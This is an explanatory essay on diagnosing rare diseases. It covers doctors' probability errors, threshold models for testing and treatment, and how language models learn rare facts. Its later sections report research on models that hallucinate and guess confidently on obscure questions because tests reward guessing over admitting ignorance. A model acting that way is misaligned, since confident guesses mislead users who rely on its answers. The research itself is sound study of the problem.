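- A 45-year-old woman without symptoms or particular risk factors comes for her annual visit. The disease in question is breast cancer, and the test is a mammogram.
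- A 43-year-old woman has chest pain that isn't typical of heart disease, a normal electrical recording of the heart and no risk factors. She may have cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the test is an exercise stress test.
- A 65-year-old man with arthritis mentions foul-smelling urine but has no pain or difficulty urinating. The question is whether he has a urinary tract infection, and the test is a urine culture.

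For each patient, the practitioners estimated the probability of disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The survey didn't supply base rates, so they had to rely on their own estimates. A panel of doctors then derived the correct ranges from published research. The table gives the practitioners' median estimates, with those ranges in brackets.

| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
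|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

All twelve medians are too high, some by more than the two- to tenfold range that Morgan and colleagues describe. The median estimate for breast cancer was 17 to 25 times too high before a mammogram and more than 100 times too high after a negative one. Fully trained doctors did somewhat better than residents on the pre-mammogram estimate, with a median of 2% instead of 5%, but that is still at least six times the true figure.

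Most of the error came from starting with the wrong pretest probability. A positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio of 13 to 33, which would raise a pretest probability of 5% to between 41% and 63%. The median answer of 50% is therefore about what a correct calculation from that 5% would produce. But individual practitioners varied widely, and their answers implied a median likelihood ratio of 44, which is somewhat too high.

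By contrast, practitioners trusted a positive stress test far too much. Its likelihood ratio is only 2 to 2.7, so even someone who put the chance of disease at 10% before the test should have ended at around 20%, but the median answer was 70%. Practitioners also gave too little weight to a negative mammogram, after which their median estimate stayed at 5% when it should have fallen to about 1% or less.

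These results weaken the defence that doctors assume a pretest probability of about 50% because they order tests only when they are unsure. The practitioners' estimates were too high, but far below 50%. They put the chance of breast cancer at 5% before the mammogram and the chance of ischaemia at 10% before the stress test.

Morgan and colleagues also included a version of the Casscells question that replaced the false positive rate with a specificity of 95% and stated that the sensitivity was 100%. In the original wording, somebody could take "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are false, which would make 95% the right answer. The median answer to the new version was still 95%, so this misunderstanding can't be the main explanation for that answer.

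After a positive stress test, 78% of the practitioners said they would treat the woman for cardiac ischaemia, although her chance of having it was at most 11%. After a positive urine culture, 71% said they would prescribe antibiotics to the man with arthritis.

Some of the overestimates have innocent explanations. Many of the practitioners worked in academic hospitals, where patients are sicker than average, so their estimates of how common a disease is may be right for their own patients but too high for those in the survey. This is the reference-class problem again. For the urinary infection, some may have used an older definition that counted harmless bacteria in the urine as an infection. One participant objected that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine", and a doctor who never thinks in percentages may write 80% to mean little more than "I would treat this". But patients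 who ask about their chances need a real probability, and most of these practitioners would have given them a bad one.

### Zebra retreat

Medical teachers tell students to think of horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats, meaning they should consider common causes before rare ones. Doctors can take this sound advice too far. LITFL's *Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, a catalogue of thinking errors in emergency medicine, includes "zebra retreat", which means backing away from a rare diagnosis even though the evidence points to it. The term is associated with the emergency physician Pat Croskerry.

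Counting the base rate twice is roughly the reverse of base-rate neglect. In the first section's example, two unrelated findings raised the probability of a 1-in-10,000 disease to about 50%. That figure already accounts for how rare the disease is, so a doctor who dismisses the diagnosis because "it's so rare" is counting the rarity a second time.

Doctors may also retreat from a rare diagnosis for reasons unrelated to probability. They may worry that colleagues will doubt them, or that they will seem unrealistic and waste time and money, according to Admired Leadership, a management website. Workload probably adds to the pressure. Croskerry (2002) describes emergency doctors responsible for up to ten patients at once. A doctor in that position may not have time to investigate a rare disease.

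Nobody seems to know how common zebra retreat is. To count cases, researchers would need to know which diagnoses doctors suspected and then dropped, but the studies of diagnostic delay didn't record this. In the Rare Barometer survey, 781 people had a genetic test despite their doctors' hesitation. Some of those doctors may have been retreating, but others may never have suspected a genetic disease.

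### Rare events on paper and in experience

Research on gambling choices suggests one reason why people can give rare events either too much weight or too little. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues distinguish between two ways of learning about a risk. People may read a description of the possible outcomes, as in the leaflet that comes with a drug, or they may have only their own experience, as when they decide whether to cross a busy street. They tend to overweight rare events they read about, but behave as if they underweight those they know from experience.

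Suppose people can choose between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 points. The average loss is the same. People who have only read the description tend to accept the certain loss, but after a few rounds of seeing the results, they come to prefer the gamble.

Small samples are part of the explanation. Someone who has watched the gamble five times has a 77% chance of never having seen the big loss. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report that Fox and Hadar attributed the gap to this kind of sampling error. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events more than small samples can explain.

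These experiments can't prove anything about doctors, because diagnosing patients is not the same as choosing between gambles. But doctors also face the problem of small samples. Consider a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and family doctors with 2,000 patients each. About 82% of these doctors will have no patient with the disease. Each of the others will have at least one, which makes the disease look at least five times as common as it is. If doctors relied only on their current patients, most would underestimate how common the disease is and the rest would overestimate it. Morgan and colleagues suggest that memorable cases also distort doctors' estimates, because doctors may base them on improbable events or missed diagnoses.

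### Overestimating disease on paper and missing it in the clinic

A questionnaire names the disease, which draws attention to it, and the doctor only has to estimate how likely it is. In the clinic, the doctor has to think of the disease first. A doctor who would greatly overestimate the probability of a rare disease on a questionnaire may never consider it when a tired patient with weak legs walks in.

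Overestimating one disease can also cause a doctor to miss another. The probabilities of all the explanations for a patient's illness can't add up to more than 100%, unless the patient has several diseases at once. When practitioners gave the coughing woman an 80% chance of pneumonia, they left 20% for everything else, but according to the published evidence, something else was the cause in 58% to 75% of such cases. After a clear X-ray, other causes accounted for 81% to 90% of cases, but 73% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics. That may be a reasonable precaution, since pneumonia can be dangerous and the antibiotics may do little harm, but it becomes a mistake if the doctor then stops looking for other causes.

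Patients with rare diseases are often first diagnosed with a more common one, like the people with Pompe disease whose doctors first blamed degenerative back disease or depression. A doctor who is too confident in the common diagnosis has little reason to look further. This doctor would appear to overestimate disease on a questionnaire about back disease, but to miss a rare disease in a study of diagnostic delay.

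## When is an unlikely possibility worth mentioning or testing for?

An unlikely possibility is worth acting on if the expected good for people who have the disease outweighs the expected harm to people who don't. For bleeding around the brain, which can kill within hours but is treatable, a probability below 1% can justify a scan. For a slow disease that no treatment can change, even a 25% probability might not. A doctor can therefore be almost sure that a headache is a migraine and still be right to order a scan to check for bleeding.

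### When to treat without being sure

In 1975, two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a threshold model for making such decisions. It starts with a doctor who has no more tests to run and must decide whether to treat a patient. The doctor needs to know the probability of the disease, the benefit of treatment (how much it improves the outcome for someone who has the disease) and the harm (how much it worsens the outcome for someone who doesn't).

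Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the threshold by comparing the expected outcomes of treating and not treating. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p × benefit on average and loses (1 − p) × harm. The gain and the loss are equal when

p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm

Solving for p gives the action threshold for treatment:

treatment threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

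If the benefit and harm of treatment are equal, the doctor should treat when the disease is more likely than not. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, a probability of 1% is enough. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

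The formula also helps in judging the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey, most of whom would have treated a woman for cardiac ischaemia when her chance of having it was at most 11%. At 11%, treatment makes sense if it helps people with ischaemia at least eight times as much as it harms people without it. The practitioners were wrong about the probability, but that alone doesn't prove that they were wrong to treat.

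### When to test

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a test to the model. The test may be wrong, and it may do harm of its own. There are now two thresholds:

- Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because the disease is too improbable to justify the test's harms and false alarms.
- Between the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should test and act on the result.
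- Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat straight away, because even a negative result would leave the disease too probable to ignore.

Both thresholds follow from the same kind of balance as before. At the testing threshold, the expected benefit of finding the disease equals the harm of the test plus the expected harm of treating people with false positive results:

testing threshold = (false positive rate × harm + harm of test) ÷ (false positive rate × harm + sensitivity × benefit)

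At the test-treatment threshold, the advantage of testing is that people without the disease avoid treatment. This has to make up for the harm of the test and for the cases it misses:

test-treatment threshold = (specificity × harm − harm of test) ÷ (specificity × harm + share of cases missed × benefit)

A safe and accurate test is worth doing over a wide range of probabilities. As a test becomes more harmful or less accurate, the range narrows and can disappear.

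### A sudden, severe headache

A subarachnoid haemorrhage is bleeding into the space around the brain, often from a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). It affects 2.3 to 21.5 people in 100,000 each year, according to *Diagnosis of subarachnoid haemorrhage*. *Spontaneous Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Carpenter, Hussain and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 22 studies of people who came to hospital with a headache that made doctors suspect a bleed. In recent studies, 7.5% of these patients had one. Up to a quarter of people with a bleed die within 24 hours, and without early treatment up to half die within three months.

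Carpenter and colleagues used the threshold model to work out when to look for a bleed. Their "treatment" was angiography, which takes images of the arteries to find the aneurysm before surgeons repair it. They set the benefit of an immediate diagnosis at 0.8 and the harm of angiography at 0.02, mostly for radiation, reactions to the injected dye and a small risk of stroke. If no other test existed, angiography would be worthwhile when the probability of a bleed was above 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or 2.4%.

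An ordinary CT scan of the head is safer, and they set its harm at a quarter of angiography's, or 0.005. More than six hours after the headache starts, the scan detects about 89% of bleeds. If we assume it gives no false alarms, the testing threshold is 0.005 ÷ (0.89 × 0.8), or 0.7%. The typical patient's 7.5% chance of a bleed is more than ten times that, so the scan is clearly worthwhile, even though more than nine in ten of these patients don't have one.

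This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact benefit. The scan would still be worthwhile at 7.5% if the benefit were as low as 0.08, rather than the 0.8 that Carpenter and colleagues used. They call 0.8 optimistic, and large trials found that up to 35% of treated patients still had poor long-term outcomes.

The table gives their thresholds for the scan and for a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the lower back with a needle to check for traces of blood.

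| Test | Harm of test | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan within 6 hours | 0.005 | About 0.7% | Nearly 70% |
| CT scan after 6 hours | 0.005 | About 0.7% | About 10% |
| Lumbar puncture, judged by the fluid's colour | 0.01 | About 2% | About 7% |

When a patient with a sudden severe headache had a clear scan, doctors traditionally did a lumbar puncture in case the scan had missed a bleed. Walton, Hodgson and colleagues found in *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department with sudden onset severe headache* (2022) that scans within six hours detect 98.7% of bleeds. Patients scanned that early had a 10.8% chance of a bleed beforehand, and a clear result reduced it to 0.15%. Doctors would have to investigate 658 patients with clear early scans further to find one bleed. Between 6% and 30% of lumbar punctures cause a headache, so 658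 of them would cause roughly 40 to 200 headaches and produce about 30 false positives. Since 2022, British guidelines have advised against routinely offering a lumbar puncture after a clear early scan.

The decision is closer after a later scan. In one large study, later scans detected only 85.7% of bleeds. At that rate, a patient with a 7.5% chance of a bleed before the scan would still have a 1.1% chance after a clear scan, which is below the 2% threshold for a lumbar puncture. But a patient who minded the puncture half as much as Carpenter and colleagues assumed would have a threshold of about 0.8%, and should have the test.

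Doctors can also misstate the remaining risk. Some tell patients that because the scan detects 95% of bleeds, a clear result leaves a 1 in 20 chance of a ruptured aneurysm. Carpenter and colleagues point out that this would be true only if the patient was certain to have a bleed before the scan. If the chance was 1 in 10 beforehand, it is about 1 in 180 after a clear result. The doctors David Eddy studied made much the same mistake with mammograms.

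### The same probability with a slower disease

Suppose the same scan were equally good at detecting a disease that progresses slowly and has no effective treatment. A diagnosis could still end a long search and help a family plan. If we set the benefit of a diagnosis at 0.02 instead of 0.8, the testing threshold rises from 0.7% to 28%. A 7.5% chance would then be too low to justify scanning for this disease, though it is high enough to justify scanning for a bleed.

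A diagnosis can be beneficial even when it doesn't lead to treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses the broader term "decision threshold", which also covers referring patients or telling them that they have an untreatable disease. Some people would very much want to know and others would rather not, so the 0.02 threshold could be much too low or too high for a particular patient.

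Whether to test now also depends on how long the doctor can safely wait. With a slow disease, the doctor can often wait a few months and test if new symptoms appear, so the relevant benefit is how much better it is to test now than later. With a bleed in the brain, waiting could be fatal. The threshold can also change as a patient's condition does. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill.

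### When to mention a disease

Mentioning a disease is also an action, so the same formula applies. The harm is the mention's effect on people who don't have the disease, and the benefit is its effect on people who do. An adviser that says nothing avoids that harm but may delay a diagnosis, by hours for a bleed and by years for many rare diseases.

By the first section's estimate, at most about 11 in 100,000 people who have ever had a muscle twitch have ALS, or about one for every 9,000 who don't. Mentioning ALS to all of them would be worthwhile only if it helped each person with ALS more than 9,000 times as much as it hurt each of the others. An adviser could instead tell everyone to see a doctor if a limb gets weaker, which should keep much of the benefit and frighten far fewer people.

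The harm of mentioning an unlikely possibility includes any harm from what follows, such as tests and surgery. Between 1% and 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, so a search for a bleed will sometimes find one that is unrelated to the headache. In one study that Carpenter and colleagues cite, doctors did angiography on 103 patients whose scan and lumbar puncture had both been clear, and found two aneurysms, about as many as we would expect in 103 people without headaches. Surgeons may still advise an operation, and the patient has to live with knowing about the aneurysm, with or without surgery.

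White and Horvitz tried to measure how often web searches for a common symptom led to searches for a serious disease. They analysed 11 months of browsing records from 8,732 people who had searched for at least one of 12 symptoms, such as headache or twitching. They defined an escalation as a search for a symptom followed, in the same session, by a search for a serious illness or a graver form of the symptom. For example, a person might search for "headache" and later for "brain tumor treatment".

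White and Horvitz's program found escalations in 5.3% of 11,158 sessions and a move to a harmless explanation, such as caffeine withdrawal, in 7.4%. Both figures are too low, because the program recognised only certain pairs of symptoms and diseases. They checked 250 of the remaining sessions by hand, found many that the program had missed, and concluded that about a third of all sessions contained an escalation. But that third includes people who typed the serious disease before the symptom or together with it, so the search can't have led them from one to the other. Without those people, the estimates from the hand-checked sample are about 20% for escalations and 17% for moves to a harmless explanation.

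People who escalated seldom went back to harmless explanations in the same session. A larger share of the pages they read came from government, academic and non-profit sites than for people who didn't escalate. Worried people may look for reliable sources, but this also suggests that reliable information doesn't always calm them. The records don't show whether people searched out of fear or curiosity. They also date from when people read lists of web pages, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots that write a single answer.

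In the survey that accompanied the study, 122 of the 515 respondents said that something they read online had persuaded them to make a medical appointment they would otherwise probably not have made. The appointment reassured 73% of them that their worries weren't justified. White and Horvitz conclude that only one in four had a condition that warranted the visit, but the survey measured reassurance, and people can stay worried without being ill. If one in four did need a doctor, that would be a good result by the standards of the threshold model, since doctors scan for bleeds at a much lower rate of success.

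### How to mention it

An adviser can reduce the harm of mentioning a disease by making clear how unlikely it is. Search engines don't rank pages by how likely the diseases are, but more than three-quarters of White and Horvitz's respondents had at some time read the order of results that way, and nearly a quarter did so often or always. White and Horvitz also suspected that frightened users made the rankings worse, since they may click on the most alarming pages, and search engines may promote the pages people click on.

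White and Horvitz recommended showing how common each disease is, for the user's age where possible, next to the harmless explanations for the same symptom. They also suggested telling people when a serious possibility isn't urgent. In a follow-up, *Predicting Escalations of Medical Queries Based on Web Page Structure and Content* (2010), they built programs to predict from a page's layout and content whether its reader would go on to search for a serious disease. If such predictions work, how a page presents a disease may matter as well as whether the disease is mentioned at all.

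A good adviser might tell a patient with a sudden headache that a bleed is unlikely, perhaps 1 chance in 13, but dangerous enough to need a scan today.

### Whose harms, and on what scale?

The model requires putting benefits and harms on one scale, and there is no agreed way to do that. Carpenter and colleagues had to compare death or disability now with a headache after a lumbar puncture and a cancer that radiation might cause decades later. They admit their numbers are somewhat arbitrary and provide a calculator so doctors can try others. They also cite an estimate that a head scan's radiation carries a lifetime cancer risk of almost 1%. If we counted such a cancer as a total loss, the scan's harm would be about 0.01 and its testing threshold would double to 1.4%. That is still far below 7.5%, but it could change the decision for someone with a 1% chance of having the disease.

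Patients also weigh the same harms differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by how much the patient minds it compared with the harm of the disease. Suppose a treatment seriously harms 1% of patients, the disease would cause equally serious harm in 40% of people who have it, and treatment halves that risk. The threshold is then 1% ÷ (0.5 × 40%), or 5%. For a patient who minds the treatment's harms twice as much as the disease's, the threshold is 10%. Patients have preferences about tests for headaches too. In one survey that Carpenter and colleagues cite, 75% of patients preferred angiography to a lumbar puncture after an inconclusive scan.

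Doctors' feelings can also change the threshold for acting. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) argue in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* that doctors weigh the regret they would feel over failing to treat a sick patient against the regret over harming a healthy one. A doctor who dreads missing a bleed will act at a lower probability than the expected outcomes justify. This may explain how doctors behave, but it doesn't show that their patients are better off. A company whose chatbot gives medical advice could have a similar bias if it feared lawsuits over missed diseases more than complaints about needless worry.

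The model also assumes that the probability of a disease and the outcomes are independent, which is false when doctors define the disease by the event they want to prevent. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot has a recurrence only once a new clot appears, so including clots in both the probability and the harm would count them twice.

Another problem, which Mungan identifies in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, is that the model recommends too little testing because it treats every test as simply positive or negative, although many tests give a number. For example, Carpenter and colleagues called a lumbar puncture positive above 1,000 red blood cells per microlitre. But in one of the studies they reviewed, a count under 100 practically ruled out a bleed, a count over 10,000 had a likelihood ratio of 6.3, and anything in between had a ratio of only 1.6. A doctor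 who knows the count learns more than one who knows only that the test was positive, so the test may be useful over a wider range than the 2% to 4% that Carpenter and colleagues calculated for cell counts.

### Many small checks

An adviser that applied the threshold model to one rare disease at a time could still recommend far too many tests. Suppose a tired patient could have any of 200 rare diseases, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each disease has its own blood test with 99% specificity. The chance that the patient has one of the diseases is about 2%. If the patient takes all 200 tests and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 87%, and the average patient would get two false positives.

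If each of these 200 tests did more good than harm, and their effects were independent, doing all of them would also do more good than harm. There are about 100 false positives for each true case whether the doctor orders one test or all 200. But small harms are easy to leave out. Ten minutes of worry or a few minutes of a nurse's time may seem negligible for one test, but they add up over 200. The harms can also grow faster than the number of tests, because a patient who has had several false alarms may ignore the next warning.

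Small errors in the probabilities also add up. If an adviser gave each of the 200 diseases a 1% chance, each estimate might seem cautious, but together they would imply that the average patient has two rare diseases.

Even for a single disease, a rule designed to miss almost nothing can flag most patients who don't have it. Under the Ottawa rule, doctors investigate a sudden, severe headache for bleeding around the brain if the patient is 40 or older or has any of five other features, such as a stiff neck or a headache that began during exertion. Walton and colleagues found that the rule catches 99.5% of bleeds but flags 76% of patients without one. So many false alarms are defensible for a condition this dangerous, but an adviser that used equally cautious rules for thousands of rare diseases would send nearly everyone for tests.

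Some of the harm also falls on people the adviser never talks to, because a referral that is barely worthwhile for one patient takes an appointment that someone else may need more. An adviser can reduce the harm by choosing steps that give evidence about many diseases at once. For example, a doctor can check a patient's strength and reflexes in a few minutes, learn which of dozens of nerve and muscle diseases are more or less likely, and then order only the one or two tests that are still worth doing.

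## What do language models learn about rare things from their training data?

Language models learn rare facts less reliably than common ones, because training mostly rewards them for predicting what appears often. The leading models of 2025 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts researchers tested, including the rare ones, but they recalled the rare ones less often when asked. Training text also misrepresents how common diseases are, because people write far more about some than about others. A model can therefore miss a rare disease that its training text seldom mentions, or suggest one too often if the text mentions it frequently.

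### Why rare things are hard to learn

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, many billions of times. As it goes along, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the words that really came next more probable. The penalty for each word is its loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct word)

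Training minimises the average loss over all the text, so a rare fact has very little effect on it. Suppose a million training sentences describe people with weak legs, and 100 of them are about one rare disease. The model gives the correct word a probability of 1% in those 100 sentences and 80% in the rest. Raising the 1% to 90% would make a big difference to people with the disease, but it would reduce the average loss by only 0.00045. Raising the 80% to 81% would reduce it by 0.0124, about 28 times as much.

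A model could improve on both, but often doesn't. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the reasons. Training seldom adjusts a model for a rare fact, and later adjustments for common text can overwrite the earlier ones. Models also store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and the interference affects rare features most. Rare names have a further disadvantage because models read text in chunks that suit common words and break unusual words into fragments.

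Rare cases that resemble common ones are especially hard for language models. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in 18th-century France, for whom a model may predict "peasant" because that is the most likely description. Similarly, a model that reads about an adult with weak hips and a sore back will usually be right to predict a back problem. To recognise the rare patient who has Pompe disease instead, it has to learn from only a few examples which details distinguish the two conditions.

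### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much a model's knowledge depends on the number of relevant documents in its training text. For a trivia question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a program counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The method is rough, since of 300 documents they checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

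Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who could look at the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the model's lower accuracy on those questions isn't simply because they are harder.

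To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions with few, because the first model could hardly answer them either.

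More text of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because the same facts tended to be rare in all five text collections in the study (rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97). Accuracy improved so slowly with model size that a model would have needed between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters to match people on the rare questions (the paper gives both figures).

Letting models look things up worked better. Models answered questions about rare facts much more accurately when the researchers gave them the right paragraph from Wikipedia. Even three paragraphs from a simple search program helped, especially with rare facts. A later section covers whether this also works in medicine.

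### Stored but hard to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly because it never learned the fact or because it failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the word before the answer and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to correctly answer each of four questions about it, without the passage, in more than half of its attempts.

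GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of all the facts. The table compares facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. "Thinking" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-visited pages | Most-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
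| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Storage was almost equal, but direct recall differed by 21 percentage points, and thinking closed less than half of that gap. Across the models built for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. This suggests that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

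These results make Kandpal and colleagues' forecast about model size look too pessimistic, at least for facts of this kind. But even an obscure Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a disease that appears in three journal articles. A model may also have been able to infer some answers from the passage, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that could be guessed.

GPT-5 also recalled fewer of its stored facts when a question reversed the order of the original text (74%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). A model might know that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but be unable to say which famous band played its first concert there. When the researchers offered several possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others.

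If the same is true of medical facts, diagnosis is the difficult direction, because a textbook entry usually starts with the disease and lists its symptoms, while a patient starts with the symptoms. A model could then describe a rare disease well when given its name but fail to think of it when given its symptoms. Similarly, doctors answering a questionnaire that names a disease might never have considered that disease in the clinic.

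Other steps can keep a model from stating a fact it has stored. Many systems choose each word at random from the most probable candidates and discard the rest, which may include the correct but unusual one. Badhe and colleagues add that the later training that makes models helpful and safe can lead them to avoid obscure questions or answer them vaguely.

### Why a good learner memorises single cases

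Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that when the data have a long tail of rare cases, ignoring examples seen only once can make a model less accurate, even though any one of them could be a mistake or a freak case.

Suppose a hospital has records of 50,000 patients, and just one of them had a certain odd combination of symptoms. Remembering that patient's diagnosis will be useful if the combination occurs in 1 patient in 50,000, but almost certainly won't be if it occurs in 1 in 50 million. A learner can't tell from a single record which is true, so to keep the useful cases it has to memorise the useless ones as well.

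Feldman's result puts a price on not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong

Here τ is the average frequency of the kinds of case that turn up exactly once in the data. If α is the frequency of a kind of case and n is the number of examples, then

τ = E[α² × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E stands for the average over all the kinds of case. The weight α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance of seeing that kind exactly once.

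Feldman considers a training set of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of case, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the set, and each one the model fails to learn lowers its accuracy by at least 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. If it learned none of them, it would have to guess on 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8%, of new cases. With ten equally common labels, it would guess a tenth of these correctly, so its error rate would be about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which would still be wrong about 15% of the time.

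The proof assumes that the model can't work out the label of a one-off example from the other examples. A model may not need to memorise a rare disease whose symptoms are logically connected to its cause. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments with images and text support Feldman's account, but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. It also warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong, as they might be in medical records full of misdiagnoses. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can use memorised rare examples in new combinations, as well as to recognise near-copies.

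Memorising patients conflicts with protecting their privacy. Training methods with strong privacy guarantees prevent a model from depending much on any one person's record, and Feldman shows that the resulting loss of accuracy can be greatest for less common groups. A hospital that trained a model this way might protect the privacy of patients with rare diseases while making the model worse at diagnosing them.

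### Facts seen once and confident errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state as fact, with facts that appear only once in the training data. The paper uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them were each the only one recorded of its species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

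The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only one about that person, then about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. It can't work out a birthday from anything else, so if it names a date, it will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

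error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. This kind of miscalibration tends to be small after ordinary training.

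With a billion birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 19%, minus δ. With a million, this minimum falls to about 8%, because the third term grows to 12%. It is also hard to know how many facts appear only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the result, raises this question about training text that might cover the entire web.

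The symptoms of a disease are less arbitrary than a birthday, so the bound applies to them less directly. If a disease weakens the muscles, a model can infer that patients may struggle with stairs, but that information is much less useful for identifying the gene responsible.

The bound applies only to a model that has been trained just to predict text. Further training can teach it to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination isn't inevitable. They blame its persistence partly on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

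"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 90%, a mistake loses nine points and a correct answer earns one. This is the same calculation as the treatment threshold in the previous section, with a harm of 9 and a benefit of 1.

Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025), in *CoLoTa*, showed how readily models guess about obscure subjects. They took true-or-false questions about famous people and places and rewrote them around little-known ones. For example, a question about whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were president became one about whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o1 model dropped from 88% to 67% accuracy, but it still answered 97% of them.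 The researchers also made some of the new questions more complicated, so obscurity may not account for the whole drop. In addition, o1 is now an old model.

Reducing hallucinations could make a model worse at rare cases. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced them by making a model assign more probability to facts it had learned well. A similar change to a medical adviser might prevent it from inventing symptoms but also make it favour familiar diseases over rare ones.

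### Correcting for how common each disease was in training

A classifier, a program that chooses from a fixed list of diseases, can also favour the common ones. It gives each disease a score, or logit, which combines how well the patient fits the disease with how often the disease appeared in the training data. Logit adjustment removes the effect of frequency:

adjusted score = score − ln(frequency in the training data)

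Suppose 99% of the patients in the training data had a common disease and 1% had a rare one. A new patient has a finding that is 20 times as likely with the rare disease as with the common one.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| ln(frequency in training) | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| ln(relative probability of the finding) | 0 | 3.00 |
| Score (sum of the two) | −0.01 | −1.61 |
| Probability according to the score | 83% | 17% |
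| Adjusted score | 0 | 3.00 |
| Probability according to the adjusted score | 5% | 95% |

The original classifier chooses the common disease, while the adjusted one chooses the rare disease. If new patients resemble those in the training data, the correct probability of the rare disease is 17%, and 95% is far too high. The adjusted score would be correct if both diseases were equally common, so treating it as this patient's probability neglects the base rate.

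The adjustment is still useful for making a classifier do equally well on every disease, rather than diagnose as many patients correctly as possible. It is also a good first step when moving a classifier to a new population, if someone then adds the log of each disease's frequency there. This patient's probability of having the rare disease would be 83% in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have it, and 2% in a practice where 1 in 1,000 do.

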